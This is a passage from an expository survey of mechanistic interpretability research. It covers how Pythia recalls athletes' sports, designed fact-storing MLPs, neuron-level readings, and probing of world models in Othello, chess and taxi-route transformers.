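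### From the name to the sport

To find out where the lookup happens, the team applied the L16H20 formula to earlier layers, subtracting each layer's own average. The formula identified the sport of about 90% of athletes by layer 6, and accuracy largely levelled off by around layer 8. Yet path patching had shown that MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 strongly affect L16H20's input. The team hypothesized that these layers amplify an existing signal. Amplification makes the model more confident but rarely changes which sport has the highest score, so it has little effect on accuracy.

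The team next removed the rest of the prompt and gave the model only the athlete's name after a start-of-text marker. They could still read out the sport, with slightly lower accuracy. The model therefore appears to retrieve the sport whenever it processes the name, whether or not the prompt requires it.

Replacing the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average also did little damage, but removing attention layer 0 or 1 did severe damage. The first two layers therefore combine the tokens of a name, and later MLP layers can do most of the lookup at a single position.

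| What the team kept | Athletes classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 100%, because of the filter |
| Full prompt, layers before 16, then the L16H20 formula | 98% |
| Full prompt, layers up to 6, then the formula | about 90% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, MLP layers up to 15, then the formula | 94% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, MLP layers up to 6, then the formula | 85% |

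The 98% measures how well a single linear step can replace the readout. The 90% measures how early the sport becomes readable in an otherwise intact model. The last two figures measure how much of the lookup the MLP layers can do without the prompt or any later attention. The team stopped at layer 6 partly for convenience, since accuracy rose fairly continuously as they added layers, with smaller gains after about layer 5.

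These figures are all for a choice among three sports, where random guessing would be right about a third of the time. They don't show whether the same layers can distinguish a point guard from a centre, or a player in Boston from one in Chicago. A testbed limited to basketball would need attributes like these, because all its players would play the same sport.

The first step turned out to be especially simple for names of two tokens. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer work in parallel, so MLP layer 0 receives only the vector for the token itself and acts as a second table of word vectors. MLP layer 1 could be left out at a cost of about four percentage points. When the team also fixed the attention patterns at their average values, the vector that reached MLP layer 2 was a plain sum:

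$$x = e_{\text{first}}(\text{Tim}) + e_{\text{last}}(\text{Duncan}) + b$$

Here $e_{\text{first}}$ and $e_{\text{last}}$ are separate tables of vectors, so "Duncan" has one vector as a first name and another as a surname, and $b$ is a constant. The sum contains both names but predicts the sport poorly. The sport is easy to read five MLP layers later.

### Trying to explain the lookup

The Google DeepMind team next tried to explain what happens in those five layers, which contain about 50,000 neurons. On their own, these layers recalled the sport for 86% of the filtered two-token names.

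A sum of two name vectors is an awkward starting point for looking up a person. Suppose that $f$ is a score for "plays basketball" and that it is a linear function of the sum. Then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

because both sides contain the same four name vectors. If the scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are high, at least one of the recombined names must also have a high score, whoever that person is. The non-linear step inside each MLP layer has to break this link, and the team tested two ideas about how it does so.

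Under the simpler hypothesis, **single-step detokenization**, individual neurons would each recognise a combination of names, roughly by computing $\max(0, \text{is Michael} + \text{is Jordan} - 1)$, which is 1 if both parts are present and 0 otherwise, and then output all the facts the model has stored about that person. If this were correct, none of the five layers would need to use another's results. But when the team cut the connections between pairs of layers, performance dropped significantly, especially for connections that started at MLP layer 2.

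The same neurons should also matter for every fact about one person. The team collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, removed the neurons one at a time, and compared the effects on the nine answers. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

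A more elaborate test looked at where the AND takes place. Let $A$ mean that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan, and let $E$ be a neuron's average activation in each case. The team calculated

$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B)$$

A neuron that computes a perfect AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron that only adds the evidence from the two names gives 0, and one that responds to either name gives −1. For neurons that directly affect the readout, the team measured how much of this quantity arose in each neuron's own non-linear step. The median was about 23%, so most of the combining had usually happened in earlier layers. The team was wary of relying on this experiment because it was complicated and involved many subjective choices, but its results agreed with those of the simpler experiments.

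The **hash and lookup** hypothesis allows for several stages. Early layers would turn each full name into a nearly unique code, unrelated to the codes for similar names, and later layers would match the codes to sports. In its pure form, this hypothesis also failed. A probe could not read the sport from an unstructured code, so its accuracy should stay at chance until the lookup begins and then jump. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a marked increase between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unfamiliar combinations of the same first names and surnames, whereas pure hashing would produce outputs of similar size for both.

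Other evidence suggested the idea might be partly right. The team used the equation above to measure how far each layer departs from simple addition. The outputs of most MLP layers were 60% to 70% of the way to losing the additive structure completely. The residual stream, which still contains the original sum, was about 30% of the way there after layer 2 and 50% after layer 6.

One experiment that seemed to support the lookup idea turned out to be misleading. For each athlete, the team removed the part of the activation that lay in the span of all the other athletes' activations. One neuron could still distinguish baseball players from the rest better than chance, which suggested that it was responding to information unique to each person. But activations are noisy, so the other athletes' activations may not fully capture a shared "plays baseball" direction. Part of that direction can survive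 the removal, so the result does not show whether the neuron was responding to personal or shared information.

### The baseball neuron

The neuron in that experiment, L5N6045, was the clearest exception to the general pattern, in which many neurons each contribute a little. Given one baseball player and one other athlete, both chosen at random, its activation was higher for the baseball player about 89% of the time.

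The neuron also affected the model's predictions. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model gave the right answer less probability. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559. The neuron does more than amplify a baseball signal from earlier layers. When the team removed the directions associated with that signal from the neuron's input, its score on the same pairwise comparison fell only from 88.7% to 83%.

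The "baseball neuron" probably does not represent baseball alone, though a researcher who had used only athlete prompts would have had no reason to suspect this. In news articles, the neuron was active mainly in passages about baseball and, to some extent, other sports such as cricket. In Wikipedia articles, it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". One reader suggested that the response to "goal" might make sense if the neuron counts against American football, which has no goalkeepers. The response to the heading is harder to explain, and the team did not investigate either response in detail.

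The small list of athletes also limited the main analysis. The team acknowledged that with 1,500 facts and about 50,000 neurons, many different accounts of what the neurons do can fit the same data. It had rejected the strict forms of both ideas, but partial hashing was very hard to test because it could fit nearly any result.

### Whether there is anything to find

The Google DeepMind team then considered whether the task itself might explain its failure. In a pure memorisation task, the examples a learner has seen don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. In a generalisation task, the examples follow rules that also apply to new cases.

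The argument depends on the difference between microfeatures, such as "is Michael Jordan", which describe one example or a few closely related ones, and macrofeatures, such as "the first name is George", which many examples share. Mechanistic interpretability usually explains a computation by dividing it into steps whose intermediate results people can understand. These results are normally macrofeatures that help with the task.

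In pure memorisation, there are no useful macrofeatures at the point of lookup. If there were, a learner could use them to make informed guesses about new examples. The intermediate results must therefore be either irrelevant macrofeatures or arbitrary combinations of microfeatures, and a network may contain both. The residual stream carries information such as "the first name is George" through all five layers, but this does little to explain how the model finds George Brett's sport.

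An exact description of every neuron is always possible on a finite list. If a neuron has an activation of 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, it represents

$$3 \times \text{is LeBron James} + 1 \times \text{is Aaron Judge} + \dots$$

and so on for all the other names. The network's answer is the result of adding many such tables together. This description is correct, but it is as long as the list of facts, and the team argued that for pure memorisation no shorter one of the usual kind exists.

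This conclusion follows largely from the definition of pure memorisation, so it applies to Pythia only to the extent that recalling sports fits that definition. The team thought it came close, though some surnames help to predict the sport, and the model may also use the cultural origin of a name. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be learned separately. Researchers can look for the rules of thumb inside a model, but those rules won't explain the exceptions.

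A model could also reach one memorised fact through another. If it had stored that Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls, it could infer that he played basketball, and his team would be a meaningful intermediate result. This would make part of the computation easier to interpret, but would not explain how the model found the team. The argument is therefore strongest for the first fact a model retrieves from a name, and weaker for anything it infers afterwards.

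The team mentioned some alternatives to the usual kind of explanation. The neurons might act as many weak classifiers, each slightly better than chance, that together give a reliable answer. The team did not know how to search efficiently through hypotheses of this kind, because each one it rejected had similar versions it had not yet ruled out. Researchers could also ask which training texts caused the model to learn a fact, without explaining how the neurons compute it.

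### The team's verdict

The team reported that it had mostly failed at the ambitious version of its goal. After six or seven person-months, it had essentially given up on explaining the lookup, though it did not claim that an explanation was impossible. It advised researchers to treat the early MLP layers as a table that turns a name of several tokens into a single useful vector. They could then study what that vector represents and how later layers use it.

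Nanda, who led the project, later described the results as fairly negative and said they had helped turn him away from ambitious reverse-engineering. He still considered the circuit analysis one of the more trustworthy studies of factual recall, though he admitted he was biased. He also thought the project had taken much longer than it should have and that little later work had built on it.

The claims about the readout and the joining of names rest on interventions that agree with one another, and the simplified circuit still works with most of the model removed. The claim that the lookup has no further structure seems much weaker, because it rests on two rejected hypotheses and a general argument about memorisation.

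### What a comparison between sports leaves out

The team compared the score for the correct sport with the score for another sport. This makes the measurement precise but hides anything that raises the scores for all sports equally. If a component adds 2 to the scores for basketball, baseball and football, the differences between them stay the same, even though the component may be why the model names a sport at all.

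Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined this missing part, mostly in the same model. They wrote their own set of facts covering several relations, such as the sport a person plays, the country a landmark is in and a country's capital. For each prompt they compared the correct answer with other facts about the same subject and with other possible answers to the same question. When the prompt asks for Kobe Bryant's sport, "NBA" and "Lakers" are other facts about Bryant, "tennis" and "golf" are other sports, and only "basketball" is both a sport and a fact about Bryant.

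Their method separates the contributions of different words within a single attention head. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. Apart from a rescaling step, the contribution of position $j$ to the score for a word $t$ is

$$a_j \, u_t^\top W_{OV} h_j$$

where $a_j$ is the attention paid to that position. Adding up these contributions over the tokens of "Kobe Bryant", and separately over "plays the sport of", shows where the head gets its effect.

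Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found four mechanisms that add to the score for the correct answer:

- **Subject heads** get at least ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the question. They retrieve facts about the person or place, including facts that nobody asked for.
- **Relation heads** get at least ten times as much from the question. They raise many possible answers, such as a range of sports, with little regard to the subject.
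- **Mixed heads** draw on both.
- **MLP layers** also raise many of the possible answers to the question.

Most of these contributions cannot produce the answer alone. Their sum is more reliable because the name and the question both support "basketball", while "Lakers" and "tennis" each get support from only one.

The results fit the athletes study well. Even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head adds to the score for "basketball", as expected if the model retrieves his sport as soon as it processes his name. The two studies also agree about head L22H17, which was consistently important only for basketball players in the athletes study and retrieved "basketball" but no other sport in the work of Chughtai and colleagues.

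One limit is that the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring words, although it was most often in first place. Another is that preliminary results suggested relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. Still, the work reveals a gap in the athletes study. Every prompt there asked for a sport, so the effect of the question never varied, and adding more athletes would not have changed that.

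### Building a lookup instead of finding one

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford designed MLPs that store a given list of facts, rather than searching for the lookup in a trained model. Each fact links an input vector, such as the one for "France", to an output vector, such as the one for "Paris".

The design uses an encoder to turn each input into a short code and a linear decoder to turn the code into the output. For $F$ facts, the code needs only on the order of $\log F$ dimensions, because a random projection into that many dimensions can keep $F$ vectors distinguishable with high probability. The number of parameters grows in proportion to $F \log F$ when the vectors are evenly spread. No method's parameter count can grow more slowly, because there are $F^F$ ways to assign one of $F$ answers to each of $F$ inputs, and recording one assignment takes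 on the order of $F \log F$ bits.

Real activations are less evenly spread than this. The Stanford group found that the number of facts an MLP can hold depends on how tightly packed the output vectors are. A measure of this packing predicted capacity with $R^2 > 0.97$, both for the designed MLPs and for normally trained ones.

A one-layer transformer with a designed MLP recalled more than 99% of the facts in a synthetic test. To prevent the transformer from storing the facts elsewhere, the group first had to remove the residual connections, so that information could not bypass the MLP, and fix some of the attention weights. It also tied the transformer's word vectors to the vectors the MLP used. In another experiment, with normally trained MLPs, the group replaced one MLP with another that held different facts. The transformer gave the new answers without further training, and its loss on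 other tokens changed by less than 3%.

These results show that a person can understand the design of a fact-storing MLP even if its intermediate code is arbitrary. They are consistent with the argument about memorisation, because a code produced by random projection has no individually meaningful parts. A researcher given such an MLP without its design might find its neurons as puzzling as those in Pythia.

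The results also don't show that Pythia uses a similar design. Its lookup is spread over several layers joined by the residual connections that Dugan and colleagues removed, and training had to make it work alongside everything else the model does. But the design could give researchers a hypothesis to test in Pythia. For instance, they could look for a small set of directions that together identify each athlete, even if no single direction has a meaning of its own.

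### Reading neurons by what they add

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows Program, challenges the original finding more directly. It lists the athletes study among the work that led researchers to give up on individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons are easier to interpret when researchers look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

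One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes the same name in both cases, though a list of the texts that activate it would look like a mixture of unrelated subjects. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

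Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which agrees with the athletes study. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but "still readable".

This mostly answers a different question from the one the Google DeepMind team could not answer. If a neuron adds to the score for "basketball" when the model reads "Michael Jordan", its contribution is easy to understand. The team wanted to know why the neuron is active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Duncan, and a description of its output does not explain this. The team had already found one neuron with a readable output, L5N6045, which adds to the score for baseball, but its account of the lookup was still incomplete.

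The new work suggests that we can learn something about a fact from single neurons even when the fact is spread over many of them, though some readers might conclude the opposite from the athletes study. It is part of a wider return to studying neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, for example, Cammarata claims that most neurons have one main job. A direct test would be to apply Shone and Dunlap's method to Pythia 2.8B and the same 1,500 athletes. If the important neurons in MLP layers 2 to 4 mostly added recognisable concepts, such as a team or a league, the lookup would have more intermediate structure than the researchers found in the athletes study.

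Facts may not be easy to remove from a model even when its neurons are readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Such knowledge is very different from athletes' sports, but the result shows why a wrong answer after an intervention is poor evidence that the model no longer stores the fact.

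## Board games and other small worlds with complete rules

The athletes study had one known answer per name, which was enough to grade Pythia's final word but not to establish what the neurons in the middle of the lookup should represent. In a board game, a program can supply the exact position and the legal moves at every point. If a researcher claims that some direction in activation space means "there is an opposing disc on D3", the program can check the claim on thousands of positions.

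Most of this research uses Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so the list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but someone has to replay the game to find out which player holds each one.

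### Recovering the board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on Othello games written as lists of moves. The model had eight layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The team gave it no rules or board, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on about 112,000 tournament games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

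On games left out of training, the version trained on random games made an illegal first choice in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the tournament version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain the low error rate. The team trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of the game tree, and that copy still erred in only 0.02% of positions.

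Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra nonlinear step got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on the random network, which suggests that it wasn't simply working out the board by itself. The team concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

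They still had to show that the model uses this board to choose moves. For each test, they took an unfinished game, picked one square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction for that square changed. Then they let the model finish its computation. They compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the model's $N$ most probable moves, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error.

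Editing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions. In another 1,000 positions that no sequence of legal moves could have produced, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions could not have appeared in training, so the model was presumably working out the legal moves from the edited board.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Less than a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes to recover the board state from the same network. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. Linear probes that classified squares as mine, yours or empty were 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes and 98.7% for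 nonlinear probes that used black, white and empty.

A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let $r$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = r\,t$$

Suppose the activation contains $r$ and $t$ along separate directions. A linear probe can only compute a score of the form $ar + bt + k$. A disc is black when $(r,t)$ is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and white when it is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. The two black scores add up to $2k$, and so do the two white scores. The black scores therefore cannot both be higher than the white scores. For the same reason, a plain sum of two name vectors could not identify an athlete.

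Such a probe can still detect the empty squares and guess the colours of the others. Over a full game about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied on average, so this strategy would get (30 + 17) / 64 = 73% right, close to what the linear probe achieved.

Whether this model represents the board linearly thus depends on the labels, even though its weights stay the same. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". The relative labels make sense in hindsight, since the rules are the same for both players. Tennis scores pose a similar problem. The umpire calls the server's points first, so "thirty–fifteen" puts a different player ahead from one game to the next. A probe for "Nadal has 30 points" could fail on a model that correctly tracks the score as "the server has 30 points".

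A researcher who tries too many labels may find some that look clean only by luck. The choice of label can also be arbitrary. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that encodes the squared distance between two objects, which one person could call a nonlinear representation of distance and another a linear representation of squared distance.

Interventions give firmer evidence that a set of labels matches what the model uses. Nanda and colleagues flipped discs by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Errors per position fell from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10, about as few as with the earlier step-by-step method. They also found attention heads that attend only to the player's own moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

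The model may not always need the whole board. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete position can. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule might be enough. Editing the board still changed the model's moves in late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the model seems to use the board alongside some shortcut.

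### Edits that reach other squares

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new model on 5 million random games and tested how precisely such edits work. In one case, an edit meant to flip the disc on A1 also flipped the disc on B2, according to the probe. The model then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board Baldwin intended but not on the board with both discs flipped.

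The directions for A1 and B2 were not at right angles, and neighbouring squares generally had similar directions. Baldwin could not tell whether the model or the probe caused this similarity. The model might store neighbouring squares in overlapping directions. But the states of neighbouring squares also tend to be related, so a probe trained for accuracy might use information about B2 to predict A1 even if the model represents them separately.

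To change many squares at once, Baldwin ran the probe's calculation backwards, computing a full activation from a desired board and overwriting the residual stream with it. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6, so the layer where a property is easiest to read is not necessarily the best place to change it.

A second experiment gave each simulated player a favourite corner of the board, a feature that Othello doesn't have. The player chose the legal move nearest that corner 80% of the time. A probe on a model trained with these games identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. A similar probe on the original model, trained on games without such players, reached 93%, because a player who favours a corner leaves discs there.

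Baldwin then tried to switch the player's preference by adding the probe's direction for another corner. In the best cases the model's first choice changed, but the old preference never disappeared, and adding more of the direction made illegal moves about as likely as legal ones. The edit also scrambled the board state decoded by the board probe. The preference direction probably contained much information about where the discs were, so Baldwin could not use it to change the preference alone, even though the probe was 99% accurate.

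### Scoring dictionaries on chess and Othello

A game also lets researchers measure how much of the board the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) capture. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on the Othello model from Li's team and as many on a chess model of the same design. The chess model had learned from 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. The team listed 128 properties of the board for Othello and 768 for chess, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

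They compared latents with properties using the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of positions with an active latent in which the property holds. Recall $R$ is the share of positions with the property in which the latent is active. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and it is 1 only if the latent is active in exactly the right positions.

The team's first measure, coverage, is the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property, averaged over all properties. The second, board reconstruction, can combine several latents to predict a property. For each property, the team used 1,000 games to find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted the property whenever any of those latents was active, and computed F1 for the whole board.

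| Best result | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An SAE can reconstruct the board well even when its coverage is poor. Suppose four latents are each active in a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and in no other positions. Each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 is only 0.4. Together they identify the knight every time, but a researcher looking for one latent per concept would not find one for this knight.

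Dictionaries with 8,192 latents also had better board scores than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures of sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from the reconstructed activations.

These scores depend on the list of properties, so a latent for a chess idea that nobody listed adds nothing to them. They also depend on how the properties are labelled. Most interpretable latents represented the board from the perspective of the player whose turn it was, so the team used only activations from just before white's move. If they had included black's turns, a latent that consistently tracked "my knight" would have looked like an unreliable latent for "white knight".

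### Fitting rules to latents

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) starts from the latents instead and searches for a rule that describes each one. The thesis uses a six-layer model trained on random games on a 6 by 6 board. In positions with $k$ legal moves, 99.62% of the model's top $k$ predictions were legal. Linear probes were again more accurate with the relative labels (98.0%) than with black and white (75.5%).

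Zhang trained an SAE on the residual stream after each layer and a transcoder for each MLP layer. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, whereas an SAE rebuilds the activation it was given. For an input $x$, Zhang's version computes

$$z = W_{enc}x + b_{enc}, \qquad h_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}h + b_{dec}$$

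where $\hat{y}$ approximates the output and each latent $i$ has its own threshold $\theta_i$. A transcoder latent therefore describes a step in the computation, with a condition on the input and a vector that the layer adds when the condition holds. When Zhang put one of these dictionaries into the model, the share of legal moves stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%.

Zhang then wrote about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of a game, covering which squares each player holds, which discs have just flipped and which moves came last. For each latent, a decision tree checked up to ten of these descriptions in sequence to predict whether the latent was active. An F1 above 0.99 means the tree makes at most about two mistakes for every 100 positions where it correctly predicts that the latent is active.

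| Layer | Transcoder latents with F1 above 0.99 | SAE latents with F1 above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 of 258 (58.1%) | 221 of 617 (35.8%) |
| 1 | 74 of 444 (16.7%) | 201 of 714 (28.2%) |
| 2 | 67 of 647 (10.4%) | 137 of 663 (20.7%) |
| 3 | 44 of 896 (4.9%) | 54 of 351 (15.4%) |
| 4 | 22 of 542 (4.1%) | 47 of 460 (10.2%) |
| 5 | 53 of 2,938 (1.8%) | 280 of 4,108 (6.8%) |

Many of the rules in layer 0 are simple. For example, one latent is active until somebody plays on either of two squares near the centre. A latent in layer 1 is active when at least 28 discs are on the board and fewer than three moves are legal, which happens near the end of a game.

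The falling percentages are partly due to the size of the last layer's dictionaries. The SAE for layer 5 has more latents that match a rule than the SAE for layer 0 (280 compared with 221), but it also has more than six times as many latents in total. The decline is clearer for the transcoder, where the number of matching latents falls from 150 to 53.

Zhang thinks some latents remain unexplained because the list of descriptions is too limited. To test this, Zhang replaced the single decision tree with a random forest of 100 trees, which can capture more complicated rules. Both the single tree and the forest reached an F1 above 0.9 for about 70% of latents. Only the forest reached it for another 13.3% of transcoder latents and 7.7% of SAE latents, and neither reached it for 13.1% of transcoder latents and 20.0% of SAE latents. Since the stronger classifier rarely helped, Zhang concludes that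 better descriptions would help more.

The rules of Othello suggest what might be missing. A move in the corner of a 6 by 6 board can trap one to four discs in each of three directions, so 12 different patterns can make it legal. A tree that tests one square at a time needs many branches to cover these patterns, though a person would call them one idea. But the comparison used a threshold of 0.9, and Zhang admits that many trees above that threshold in layer 5 are too deep for a person to understand.

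Zhang also argues that the unexplained latents must reflect the model's own representations because the dictionaries preserve the model's accuracy so well. That seems too strong, because the training method can affect how many latents match a rule. In early experiments, a different kind of dictionary, which kept a fixed number of latents active, produced latents that were much harder to interpret.

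The F1 scores may overstate how well the trees would perform on real positions. Zhang fitted the trees to samples with similar numbers of active and inactive examples. If the validation data had the same balance, a tree that flagged every active example and 1% of inactive ones would score 0.995. For a latent that is active in only 1% of real positions, about half of the positions that tree flagged would be false positives, and its F1 would be 0.67.

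Six interventions support the claim that the model uses some of these latents. In one, Zhang swapped the activations of two latents, one for "the current move is 32" and one for "the current move is 18". The probability of moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. All six experiments used positions from a single game, so they show that such effects occur but not how common they are.

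### Legal moves from an incoherent map

A model can pass these tests of legal moves and still have a poor picture of its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives every column the same probability will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Most positions allow the same next moves, and the differences between them matter only much later.

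Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are valid after only one of them. In the main experiments, a model accepts a continuation if it gives each token a probability above 1%.

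Researchers trained three transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, such as "north, east, east", based on a map of 4,580 intersections. One learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and the third from random walks through the streets.

| Training routes | Next turn is valid | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
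|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest after random changes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could read the taxi's location from the first model in 91% of cases, even though the model usually treated two routes to the same place differently. The probe works as long as the location is somewhere in the activation, but the activation can also contain traces of the route, which the model may use to predict the next turn.

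The failures made the first model worse at handling detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random valid ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The model trained on random walks still completed nearly every journey with 10% of its turns replaced.

They found a similar contrast in the two Othello models from Li's team. The random-game version did well on both tests and kept playing legal games after forced detours, but the tournament version did poorly on the tests and failed immediately when forced off course. The earlier probes had also been less accurate on the tournament version, with at best 9.4% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the random-game version. The random-game version also had far more training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the kind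 of play. In the taxi experiment, quantity alone seems a weaker explanation, because the second model had about ten times as many routes as the first and did no better at compression.

The compression test can also penalise a model for predicting people well. Suppose two Othello games reach the same position, one played by somebody who favours the top left corner and the other by somebody who favours the bottom right. A good predictor should expect different next moves, and some legal moves may fall below the threshold after only one of the games. This might explain part of the tournament version's low score, but it less easily explains that version's failure after detours.

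Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 answered every fully specified puzzle correctly. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could follow them, so its compression score was only 0.21.

### Looking for algebra in small networks

Mathematics provides even smaller worlds with complete rules. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, subject to a few rules. One example is adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to predict the results of such operations, then checked whether the networks had also learned general facts about the group that were not given in training.

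There is some evidence that networks trained on modular (clock-like) addition learned that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. During training, the networks' answers to $a + b$ and $b + a$ came to agree sooner than their answers to other pairs with the same sum, and their activations for the two orders were more alike. This evidence is modest, partly because a transformer starts with the same vector for a number in either position, apart from a position marker.

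The team found no sign that the networks treated zero, the identity element, as special. Accuracy on sums with zero tracked overall accuracy, and no network could reliably work out $g + 0$ if $g$ had been absent from training. The second test seems very demanding, because each number is an arbitrary token to the network and an unfamiliar token carries no information about its value. Learning the rule would also help little, because with 100 numbers it covers only 199 of the 10,000 possible sums.

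Kvinge and colleagues also looked for subgroups, which are smaller sets within a group that are themselves groups, such as the even numbers on a clock with 100 hours. They trained linear probes to detect whether both inputs belonged to a subgroup. As a control, they trained probes for random sets of the same size, and these usually did worse. Real subgroups can be easier to detect than random sets only if the network's activations reflect some of the group's structure.

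But the results varied between training runs, even when the settings were the same and the networks had learned the task. For permutations of five objects, the team noticed that a probe could not detect one subgroup in transformers that learned the task within 20 to 50 rounds of training, but could detect it in those that took more than 100. So a finding from one trained network may not apply to another.

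Several Othello results come from the single set of weights that Li's team published. The relative coding of the board has better support, since Baldwin and Zhang each found it in models they trained themselves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on the game and took the results as stronger evidence that such models form an internal representation of the board.

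### What a model of games leaves out

A general language model has to fit many subjects, such as Othello, tennis and French, into the same activations, so its concepts have far more opportunity to overlap than those of a model trained only on Othello. Its tokens are also more ambiguous. "Let" can be a serve in tennis or an ordinary verb, while "D3" in an Othello transcript always means the same square.

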